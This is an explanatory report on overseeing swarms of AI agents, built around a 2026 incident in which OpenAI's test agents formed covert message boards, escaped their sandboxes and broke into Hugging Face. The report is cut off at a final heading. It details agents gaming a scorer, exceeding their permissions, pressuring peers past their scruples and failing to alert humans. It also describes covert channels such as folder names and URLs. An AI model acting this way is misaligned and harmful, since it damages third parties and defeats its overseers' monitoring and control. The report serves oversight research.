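# Swarms of AI agents in cyber operations: monitoring and accountability

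## What a swarm of AI agents is, and what its overseers have to do

A swarm of AI agents is a group of AI programs that work toward a common goal by dividing tasks or sharing results. Companies use swarms to write and repair software. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran thousands of agents at once on a mathematics problem, and during 2026 criminals used groups of agents to attack banks, universities and emergency services. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. Overseers have to monitor these groups, work out afterwards what they did, and decide who is accountable. Most methods for doing this were developed for single systems and work poorly for groups.

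The word "swarm" is new in this sense. *When models identify as a swarm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces its standard use to the Hugging Face intrusion and notes that it suggests both collective intelligence and stupid or destructive behaviour. In *The Great Escape*, an analysis for Cisco's security research group Talos, Fetterman (2026) defines a swarm by its coordinated behaviour toward a shared objective, with no minimum number of agents. He adds that the whole becomes unpredictable even where each agent is explainable. The plainer test of shared work or shared results is more useful for an overseer, because a group can pass it and still behave quite predictably.

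### The parts of a swarm

An agent runs in a loop in which a large language model plans a step, the software around it carries out that step through tools, and the model uses the result to plan the next one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it has this loop. It also notes that one design can run as many copies, each with its own working context. "Agent" here means one running copy, with its own task and its own record. Ten thousand copies of one model are therefore ten thousand agents, and an investigator who knows only the model's name cannot tell which of them did something.

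Suppose a company has a large accounting program with 300 known faults. An engineer gives the job to one agent, the coordinator, which sorts the faults and starts thirty more agents with ten faults each. These agents each work in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them from other systems. They put finished repairs into a shared code store and leave notes in a forum that the company provided and can read (a sanctioned channel). Every agent produces a transcript, the record of its reasoning, its tool calls and their results. A monitor, which may be an ordinary program or another AI model, reads the agents' activity and alerts a person if, for example, an agent deletes a failing test instead of repairing the code.

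Coding tools already work roughly like this. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connected agents to one another. Commercial coding products were an exception and started worker agents for parallel sub-tasks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went further in an experiment and gave several swarms twelve hours each to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine and shared a forum and a code repository with the rest of its swarm. Anthropic had earlier used a swarm to look for bugs, a task in which one agent's miss does not damage another's work. It reports that coordination gets much harder once agents depend on each other's output.

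At the high end, Fetterman puts OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, at around 10,000 simultaneous agents over 88 hours. The attraction of using more agents is speed. He quotes a rule of thumb from Noam Brown of OpenAI that four agents that finish in half the time cost twice as much as one.

### Three ways a swarm comes about

The agents in the accounting repair are a group that a deployer builds for ordinary work. The deployer knows the members, chose the goal and can read the channels. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* suggests another example, hospital agents that fetch patient records and coordinate admissions.

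Other groups attack because an operator directs them to. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* relays findings from the security company Acronis that one person ran twelve agents against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. Some agents wrote code, some scanned websites and some carried out the attacks. They did not interact with each other, and the operator combined their work. This still counts as a swarm because the agents divided the labour, but an investigator would have to look for the connections on the operator's machines rather than in traffic between agents. NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes a larger platform, investigated by the security company TrendAI, that put at least 19 organisations through the same checking process during a short period in October 2026. Both accounts rely on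 companies that sell security products, so the details deserve some caution.

The operator's role may also be shrinking. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google's threat analysts found a multi-agent framework that turned newly released software patches into working attacks without human involvement in that step.

Some groups form without anyone planning them. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on separate test problems and intended to isolate them from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work at METR and one at Redwood Research, both non-profit AI safety organisations. They report that roughly 1,200 agents found one another through an internal store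 of software packages and used it as an improvised message board. One agent on that board handed out work to hundreds of others, though no person had made it a coordinator. Forkast, a trade publication, describes a second group that formed in a similar way. Its agents were working on timed web-search tasks and had permission to read the internet but not to write to it, yet they built message boards on a public wiki and shared answers there.

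Deliberate and unplanned teamwork are probably related. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it trains its models to cooperate through a collaboration tool it provides, and that it believes the improvised channels grew out of this training. Redwood Research warns more generally that training models to coordinate is useful but can generalise dangerously. If so, a deployer cannot assume that agents will stay separate just because nobody asked them to cooperate.

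### Who is involved

Five parties recur in this report. The developer trained the model. The provider serves it to customers and is often the same organisation. The deployer runs the agents and grants them access to systems, and the operator directs them toward a goal. The injured third party suffers the harm and may have no relationship with any of the others.

In the accounting example, the company is the deployer, its engineer is the operator, and they buy the model from an outside provider. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was the developer, provider and deployer, and no operator directed the attack. The roles were more spread out in the twelve-agent campaign. The commercial models refused to do the offensive work, so the attacker turned to weaker models that ran locally on rented hardware. No provider sees the requests sent to a local model, so one of the parties who might have noticed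 the attack was missing.

Even if a provider's records trace a swarm to an account, the account holder may not be the operator. Help Net Security describes criminals who break into companies' cloud systems and resell the stolen access to AI models, so the account may belong to one of the companies they broke into.

### Monitoring, attribution and accountability

Suppose one of the repair agents wipes a customer's invoices. Monitoring means noticing the deletion, ideally while the agent is still running, so that a person or a program can stop it. Attribution means establishing which agent issued the command and which person or organisation was behind it. Accountability means that somebody has to explain the deletion to the customer, repair the harm and bear any sanction.

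Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Reid and colleagues divide attribution into finding the agent that caused the outcome and finding the principal, the person or organisation that authorised it. An investigator may find the agent but not the principal because several people's agents shared one login. Even a complete log of the invoice deletion would not settle whether the developer or the deployer owes the customer money. Conversely, a company can accept responsibility for everything its agents do without learning which of the thirty made the mistake. Reid and colleagues recommend something close to this, with organisations assigning accountability to named roles in advance so that it does not depend on finding one decisive culprit.

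Philosophical accounts of responsibility are not yet much help with groups. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) deliberately covers only one person supervising agents in a setting with identifiable norms. Its technical architecture could accommodate more supervisors, but its analysis of responsibility does not extend easily to agents that negotiate jointly or to several people who share the oversight.

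### Why a group is harder to oversee

Reid and colleagues recount a small accident from mid-2025 that shows the central difficulty. Four agents were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file in the shared file system and gave it the list's name. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, and each spent more than eight hours looking, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list.

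Most of those transcripts look like diligent work when read on their own. An agent finds a file name, infers that a list exists and looks for it. A reviewer can see the fault only by comparing o3's transcript with Claude Sonnet's and checking the history of the file. The error spread through that file, without any message between agents.

OpenAI warns that agents can chain together software flaws, logins and access rights, and that a defender who examines each weak point separately may miss the attack they make possible together. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) finds the same problem in the screens on which people approve agents' actions, where different views show different tools in a chain and none shows the complete sequence. There may also be no faulty agent to find, because *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) argues that a collective's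 behaviour can differ greatly from the design of any agent in it.

To combine transcripts from several agents, investigators need to know which actions could have influenced which, as well as when each happened. A single transcript is a list in which each entry follows the one before. If agent A writes a note and agent B reads it, everything A did before writing it precedes everything B did after reading it. If no note, file or message connects two actions by different agents, neither could have influenced the other, and knowing which happened first doesn't help explain either. Mathematicians call this arrangement a partial order, and *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes it as the right structure for tracing causes among agents. If the only record of the note is lost, investigators can no longer see the link between A's work and B's, even if both transcripts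 are otherwise complete.

Agents are also short-lived and easy to replace. An agent stops when its task or budget ends, and anyone with access can start another copy. Reid and colleagues observe that threats of dismissal or liability do not apply to agents. A design flaw also recurs in every copy. If somebody shuts down a coordinator, its workers may carry on unless the deployer has arranged for the shutdown to reach them. On the Hugging Face message board, the founding agent passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer became the main distributor of work. Stopping the founder at that point would probably have changed little.

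What agents learn can remain available after they stop running. OpenAI found that agents in one run had recovered material that earlier agents had left in a shared cache, and had used it to regain administrator access to the service. Stopping every running agent therefore may not end the operation. Responders also have to remove the notes, files and credentials that agents leave behind, preferably storing them securely because they are evidence.

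That evidence is rarely all in one place. OpenAI held the agents' transcripts, while Hugging Face held the traces in its own systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. An alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents on July 19, but nothing yet connected the two cases. The two companies made the connection on July 20, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials OpenAI had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Reid and colleagues base their framework on how much an organisation can see and control. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can read and stop all of them. One that shares a platform with others depends on agreed rules. On the open internet, an organisation may encounter agents and be unable to identify anyone who will take responsibility for them.

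These problems get worse as the number of agents grows. One supervisor cannot review every decision of a large fleet, so overseers have to choose which agents to watch. Sampling is of limited help, because a reassuring sample from the morning may not reflect how the agents behave in the afternoon. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recommends that overseers give more weight to "sudden turns", in which a large group changes its behaviour quickly, for instance because an idea spreads from agent to agent.

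### The traces that cooperation leaves

However, agents that cooperate have to exchange something, and the exchange can leave traces that a lone agent would not. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left about 1.2 million entries on their main message board, and Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on matching those messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Fetterman similarly argues that OpenAI's escaped agents in general made their activity visible and traceable to outsiders by using public internet services as makeshift infrastructure. According to Help Net Security, Google's analysts judge that the attack frameworks criminals now use give up stealth for speed and leave marks in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch.

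This advantage may not last. Attackers who build their own infrastructure remove some of the public traces, as Fetterman concedes, and Google expects more stealth as the tools improve. The known cases are also a skewed sample, because operators who secure their servers are less likely to appear in reports. Acronis discovered the twelve-agent campaign through a misconfigured server, and the framework that Google described came to light on an exposed one. Traces help when someone keeps them and has the access and time to read them, which depends more on preparation than on luck.

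### The order of the work

The overseers' tasks build on one another. Overseers first have to identify which agents are running, for whom, and on whose authority. They can then link separate requests and actions to one operation. Only then can they monitor the operation as a whole and stop all of it, not just the agent that triggered an alert. Investigators reconstruct events from whatever the monitoring and logs preserved. Courts, insurers and the companies themselves use that reconstruction to assign responsibility, and lawmakers decide which records, reports and safeguards to require. Much of this has to be in place before anything goes wrong, because nobody can give an agent an identity or turn on its logging after it has stopped.

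## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the warnings that were missed

Two teams investigated the July intrusion in detail, and both published their findings on August 26. OpenAI released a technical report. Wijk and colleagues described what they had learned in six days on OpenAI's premises, where they worked with about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the agents' main message board. They studied the agents' behaviour between June 26 and July 13, but their remit did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident. Public information about the missed warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which was still reviewing them when it published its report.

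### Notes in a package store

OpenAI trains and tests many of its agents in sandboxes that have no open internet access. The agents still need software packages, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial program that stores packages and fetches new ones from outside. Agents from unrelated runs used the same copy through a shared credential, so they could find anything other agents had left there.

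On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive documents it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying and attacked the package store to get online. The attack failed, but the agent happened to leave a file behind. On May 12, another agent was missing a protein database file. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have a copy and left a note in the store asking for it. In its chain of thought, the text a model produces before it acts, the agent considered this unlikely to work, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers. The next day, other agents probing the store found notes like this one and added their own. By May 26, agents were using tips from this improvised message board to reach the public internet.

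Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say how the team interpreted this or whom it told.

The internal research model that later drove the intrusion was in training during these weeks. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour precedes a reward. When OpenAI searched old chains of thought after the incident, it found rare cases in which training had reinforced agents for cooperating through improvised channels when they lacked the official collaboration tool. Usually this began when one agent wrote a note for its own later use or tested a service. Another agent found the note, inferred that other agents were present and started using the same service to collaborate. In one of the training runs behind the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the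 more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

Training also rewarded agents for tampering with their environment. In one task, an agent had to set a post to a particular time on a local social media site that had no option for this. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time anyway, which earned it a reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common as the run went on.

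### An alert, an outage and a restart

On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack, gained administrator access to the package store. An agent proves success on the test by retrieving a secret piece of data called a flag. Wijk and colleagues read the transcript of the agent that OpenAI believes gained this access first. In its chain of thought, the agent had noticed that agents with different tasks were running a bulletin board and trying to help one another, so a person reading that one transcript would have learned about the board.

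The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a systematic search for open network services. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, which they found was using the package store as an improvised message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to do alarming things, so the alert may have been easy to explain away. The responders also seem not to have known about the administrator access, since OpenAI describes finding it only eight days later.

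The agents used that access for another week, running their own commands on the store and sharing credentials and results through the board. Late on July 4, their traffic overwhelmed the store and it went down. An alert on July 5 brought in responders, who found an unauthorised user account and add-ons that could execute commands. They correctly concluded that someone had taken over the store with administrator rights. OpenAI took the store offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and paused some evaluations. By the end of July 6, it had blocked the weaknesses it knew of, reported one of them to Artifactory's maker, JFrog, and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the message board as a side effect. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

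This was a reasonable repair for an ordinary break-in. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know at that point that the board existed, or did not see why communication between agents mattered. The June 27 responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another OpenAI team had seen it in May, but this information did not reach the people who decided on the restart.

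If it had, they would have had reason to ask whether the agents would build another board. The agents still shared a package store, and many of their tasks were still impossible. The internal research model had also learned in training that it might be able to reach other agents, and clearing the store could not change that. Shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were back on the public internet, and a new board appeared within a day.

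### The board of July 8

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. One of them concluded that its task was impossible, because the flaw it had to use could not affect anything that would reveal the flag. By then it had noticed that it could create folders in the package store and that agents in other sandboxes were using it too. At about 23:00 UTC on July 8, it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas.

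Others found the folder and answered in the same way. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one of them wrote in its reasoning. Wijk and colleagues count 53 agents and 1,188 messages three hours after the first message. By the end of July 13, the roughly 1,200 agents on the board had sent each other over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack, and around 95% of those were copies of the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public but which ran here with reduced safeguards. The number of attackers is an estimate, because an AI classifier sorted the transcripts.

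Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could produce the right answer to its own task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw, so they did not submit the flags. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting them. The days of work that followed, including the attack, did not improve their scores.

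Because of this mistake, agents with unrelated tasks all needed a way to make a forged success look genuine. Those that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find the first mention of it. Before the attack, much of the activity on the board was aimed at replacing the test programs with easier ones, altering transcripts or interfering with the scoring.

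### Requests, assignments and volunteers

On the first evening most agents asked questions. Later they mainly shared information and ideas. They gave themselves names, addressed messages to one another and formed teams with agents that had the same task. Customs spread by imitation. On July 10, for instance, one agent found the main listing too crowded and made a folder to serve as its own inbox. Another agent had tried this the day before, but nobody had used the folder. This time other agents adopted the idea.

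The closest thing to a manager was the newcomer that had inherited the founding agent's notes. On the morning of July 9, its chain of thought included a plan to build a way to delegate work instead of doing everything itself, and it went on to send hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators had become busier. Its influence extended beyond the agents it assigned work to directly, because agents passed parts of their assignments on to others. Of 30 agents sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it.

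Some experiments were risky for the agent that ran them. To find out how the scorer operated, an agent could leave behind a script that would message the board once scoring began. The agent would have stopped running by then, so it could not benefit from the answer, and a faulty script might make it fail its task. The coordinator therefore told several long-running agents to act as recruiters, and they looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run such experiments.

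The agents could be forceful in persuading one another. One agent promised to disable its own test program as an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the result would "save hundreds". In its chain of thought, the reluctant agent weighed its remaining budget against the benefit to the others and concluded that it should go ahead, though Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did. In a separate experiment, an agent agreed to try to provoke a reset of its own machine, and its transcript ends there. The others waited for it to report back, gave up after about ten minutes and warned everyone against repeating the test.

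It is hard to judge how much this organisation achieved. One volunteer's script revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, which no agent working alone could have learned after its run had ended. Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent, even a very long-lived one, would probably have missed several of the group's milestones. But the group never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period the researchers studied. The researchers also warn that the AI agents they used to read the transcripts may have exaggerated how well coordinated the group was.

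### The attack of July 11 to 13

On July 9, while searching for clues, the founding agent found a Hugging Face dataset with records of another AI model taking CyberGym, a test very similar to ExploitGym. Access required approval, so the agent asked the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. The next morning an agent called 38148c found working credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and it posted them. For the rest of that day the agents mostly tried to create accounts and request access to private datasets. Some dataset owners approved the requests.

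At about 04:40 UTC on July 11, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data. Wijk and colleagues found that the share of the board's agents involved in the attack then climbed from about 20% to over 90%, and hundreds dropped other work. By around 16:00, when agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, most of the traffic on the board concerned the attack. New coordinators assigned different parts of it to different agents. The coordinator that had dominated July 9 had only a small role. It took part in case Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test programs, and it seems to have disengaged when no agent found a connection.

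OpenAI reports that the agents took less than 13 hours to go from a single server process to administrator-level control across several groups of Hugging Face machines. By the end, they had run code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data.

At around 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. The researchers suspect that an outside process killed these agents, but they don't know what it was. Activity fell steeply, but the intrusion continued. OpenAI's list of events shows that the surviving agents collected more credentials that afternoon and downloaded the source code repositories shortly after midnight, nearly a day after the main coordinators had stopped. The attack ended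 when Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13.

### Conflicts, vetoes and refusals

The agents depended on shared files and machines, so they needed ways to avoid wrecking each other's work. They adopted commands such as HOLD and VETO and named owners for particular resources. Sometimes this worked well. One team had placed a modified test program in the package store and agreed that only one agent could change it. The file disappeared and the owner stopped responding. A teammate had a backup but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up what the board had done in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one vetoed this. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

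In another case an agent announced a riskier plan, gave the others about forty seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Agents also ignored requests to pause, blocked one another's traffic and overwrote files that others had asked them to leave alone. On July 13 one agent confused two names, posted under the wrong name and triggered an action by mistake. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. Nineteen had published keys by the end of that day, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

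Some agents also refused to take part in the attack. OpenAI quotes one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face's servers, judged it "clearly unethical" and stayed out. Another gained access to a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to use it for that, but carried on with other stolen credentials. When an agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset through a hijacked account, 38148c vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the agent complied. 38148c objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company, and had itself supplied the Hugging Face credentials.

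Most agents that noticed the problem continued anyway. One reasoned, "[T]ask impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The clearest example of how a group can weaken an agent's scruples comes from OpenAI. An agent that was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems stopped because nobody had authorised it to harm real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and proceeded, although the other agent had no more authority than it did.

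None of the agents is known to have told a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all of the agents' transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to report, since no user was present in the test, and did not look for a way. A few agents raised alarms on the message board instead. OpenAI therefore had no warning from inside the group, even though many of the agents had written that what they were doing was out of bounds.

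### Why the agents cooperated

The tasks explain much of the agents' behavior. OpenAI found that, before the incident, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its version of ExploitGym. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with impossible tasks could not finish and stop, so they kept looking for other routes, and the package store was one of the few things they could reach. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of tasks are impossible, which suggests that nobody has a precise count.

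Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to end up on the board. OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can buy, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. Its figures do not fully separate the amount of reasoning from the difficulty of the task, since an agent with an impossible task also tends to use more of its budget.

Once an agent had found the board, cooperating took little effort and was often useful. Agents could hand over a problem, reuse another agent's tools or leave notes for a successor. But self-interest doesn't explain all of this cooperation. Many chains of thought mention helping "peers" or the "collective" with no benefit to the agent's own task, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents using the board while avoiding the common work. The training described above is a plausible explanation.

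### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) gave its first explanation on July 21, the day after it connected the two cases. It wrote that all the evidence pointed to models "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", and that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get test solutions. Its August technical report gave the same explanation, describing agents that tried to cheat by finding the solutions online.

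Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They had an AI agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of July 11, during the hour when the most agents joined, and tag the reasons each one expressed. Most expressed more than one.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
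| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the test program | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

When asked to choose each agent's main motive, the AI chose the scorer for around 60% of agents and solutions or records for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely, and they concede that the two motives are hard to tell apart. A record of another agent's attempt might contain a solution and also show how the scorer had treated it.

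Their account still fits the facts better. The agents already had a way to produce the flags, and many were convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have been of limited use to them. They lacked knowledge of a check, which turned out not to exist. OpenAI comes close to the same view in its shorter August account, writing that most agents already had the correct flag and that, in many cases, reasoning about the scorer kept them working on Hugging Face for days afterwards.

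The agents had the answers on the first night but went on to attack another company two days later. If getting solutions had been their only goal, OpenAI could have expected them to stop once they had the answers, and could have concentrated on protecting the answer keys.

### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

The chain-of-thought monitors that OpenAI used on much of its other work did not cover these evaluations, and OpenAI reports no alert about them between the restart and July 19. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced on July 16 that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. By then, some OpenAI staff knew that agents in a hacking test had broken out through the package store at least once that summer, but nobody seems to have connected this to Hugging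 Face's announcement.

The alert on July 19 flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to the package store, where agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs that evening. On July 20, the two companies found a match between their lists of stolen credentials. Hugging Face added that its own investigation had turned up the network name of OpenAI's package store, which left little doubt that the incidents were linked. OpenAI made its involvement public the next day, ten weeks after the first note in the package store.

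OpenAI has since changed its rules on who must be told about such signals and who can stop a run. In its August technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in its shorter August account it writes that they "should have". "Should have" is fair at least for June 27, when responders had already identified the message board and the run using it, and were deciding whether to let that run continue.

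## Giving each agent an identity and limiting how agents communicate

The first message board in OpenAI's package store depended on two ordinary conveniences. Agents from unrelated runs used one credential, and all of them could leave files where the others would see them. An overseer can change both conditions before any agent starts, by working through five steps:

1. List the agents. Each running copy gets its own entry, with its model, its task, its sandbox and its start time.
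2. Give each agent its own credential (the key or token with which a program proves to a service who it is), and make it expire around the time the task should end.
3. Record the delegation chain: who authorised the agent and, if that was another agent, who authorised that one.
4. List every service in which one agent can change something that another agent can notice.
5. Close each of these channels, or log who writes to it and who reads from it.

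Giving each agent separate credentials helps an investigator trace an action to an agent and a person. Credentials don't stop agents from finding and influencing one another, so the overseer also needs a list of the channels through which agents can communicate.

### What a shared credential costs

OpenAI writes that many research workloads shared the package store's credential "by design". The agents only needed it to install software, and one credential is easier to manage than thousands. But if one agent leaves a note and another answers it using the same credential, both log entries appear to come from one user. Unless the store also recorded something else, such as each sandbox's network address, OpenAI could not have used the store's log to count the agents on the board or find out which of them wrote a message. The names agents gave themselves were unreliable, since any agent could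 post under any name, so investigators had to match messages to transcripts.

OpenAI had anticipated the general problem. Its research environment had controls against several risks, including "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions", but the shared credential increased that risk.

During the repairs of July 5 and 6, OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads. But agents were writing to each other in the rebuilt store by July 8, and on July 9 the store issued anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year. Some agents had therefore gone from sharing an identity to having none. Removing a shared credential only helps if the service then refuses everyone who lacks an individual one.

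Fixed, long-lived credentials are common elsewhere too. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect AI models to tools. Of these servers, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for issuing limited tokens that can expire. If an agent uses someone else's personal token, the service's record can point to an innocent person. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives an invented example in which an agent finds that its user's login has expired and submits code using a token labelled as a colleague's. The record then attributes the change to the colleague, who never agreed to it.

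### One delegation chain, from a person to a database

Suppose the engineer in the accounting example asks a coordinator to repair the code that handles invoices. The coordinator starts two agents. Agent A works on how the program displays invoices, so it only needs to read the database. Agent B repairs the function that removes duplicates, so it also needs to delete some test records. The company's identity service issues three tokens and signs each one so the database can detect any alteration.

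| Token | Holder | Authorised by | Permitted actions | May start agents? | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Coordinator | Engineer | Read invoices, delete test invoices | Yes, two | 18:00 |
| T2 | Agent A | Coordinator, under T1 | Read invoices | No | 15:00 |
| T3 | Agent B | Coordinator, under T1 | Read invoices, delete test invoices | No | 15:00 |

Each token should also state that its holder is an AI agent ultimately acting for the engineer. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) requires that an outside party can verify that it is dealing with an agent, which person the agent acts for, and that the agent has permission for the specific action. Before carrying out a command, the database checks the token's signature, expiry time and permitted actions, and whether anyone has revoked it. The database then logs the command with the token's number.

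At 14:12, a real customer's invoices disappear, and the log lists token T3 next to the deletion. An investigator can follow the chain from agent B to the coordinator and the engineer, and knows which transcript to open first. T3 covers only test invoices, so either somebody wrongly marked these invoices as test data or the database failed to enforce the limit. If agent B's transcript contains no such command, another program probably used its token. If the log lists no token at all, the deletion bypassed the token scheme.

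The tokens don't show why agent B deleted the invoices. Agent A may have left a note in the code store claiming that this customer was fictitious. The database would still log only T3, and the delegation chain would not point to agent A. The investigator would need a record of who wrote the note and who read it to find agent A's part in the accident.

Permissions also have to shrink, or at least not grow, as they pass down the chain. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes cryptographic methods that prevent an agent from passing on more permissions than it received. With these methods, the coordinator could not give agent A the right to delete real invoices, because T1 does not include it. It could still give agent A the right to delete test invoices, even though agent A does not need it. The survey notes that a model may choose the scope, and cryptography cannot ensure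 that the model chooses sensibly.

Setting a separate limit for each agent can let a group exceed the intended total. If the engineer allows 100 deletions in total but each of the two agents receives a limit of 100, together they can make 200. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that reserves part of a shared limit before issuing a credential for a single transaction, so agents cannot exceed the total by acting at the same time.

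Revoking access is harder when an agent has more than one superior. When the engineer revokes T1, agents A and B should lose their access too, but agent B might also be working for a second coordinator. VERA, one of the systems in the survey, lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent line of authority remains valid. This is sensible in normal operation, since cancelling one project should not disrupt another. But a responder who wants to stop agent B would have to find and revoke every line of authority.

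### Finding the channels

Thirty agents form 435 pairs, so an overseer should review each service the agents use rather than each pair. In the accounting example, these services would include the forum, code store, package store, invoice database and any shared cache or log. For each one, the overseer asks what an agent can change there and which other agents could notice the change.

Official permissions can fail to show where agents are able to leave messages. In its list of events, OpenAI calls the package store's shared credential a reader credential, yet agents used it to build the first message board without exploiting any flaw. The rebuilt board consisted of folder names. OpenAI also found agents in training that put messages into web addresses, which a shared index page then stored. An overseer who listed only the places designed for writing would have missed all of these. The overseer's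 list also has to cover every copy of a service, because agents held a two-way conversation on a second copy of the package store in June. When OpenAI finally cleared the boards on July 20, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

Giving each agent a private copy of a service can close some channels between agents. OpenAI eventually removed the package store from this research environment, and it now plans to isolate, restrict or replace the other services its agents can reach. Its published plan does not mention separate credentials for individual agents.

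Other channels have to stay open because the agents' work depends on them. SAGA, another system in the survey, requires one permission to contact an agent and another for the requests that follow. A deployer could then let agent A ask agent B about a function without letting it give agent B orders. On the July message board, one agent posted "GO" to another that was hesitating. A delegation record would have shown that the first agent had no authority to pass on, but only a service that checked the record could have stopped the action.

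Overseers should apply these controls to small models as well as their most capable ones. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) put 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, in separate containers and gave half of them tasks they could not finish. Stuck agents asked for help on a message board that nobody had assigned to them. Their configuration listed the board and no rule forbade messages, so the experiment shows that they will use an available channel, but it does not test whether they would discover a hidden one.

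Agents can also communicate through tools that people use every day. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) studied hidden text aimed at AI systems on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It found 1,519 cases in which projects used such text to direct their own agents, and in 71% of them agents were coordinating with other agents. An agent might post a hidden claim to a task, wait, and reread the discussion to see whether another had claimed it first. Dividing work this way is harmless, but a supervisor who reads the page as it normally appears would miss the exchange, so the log has to keep the underlying text.

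### Agents that found each other's work on GitHub

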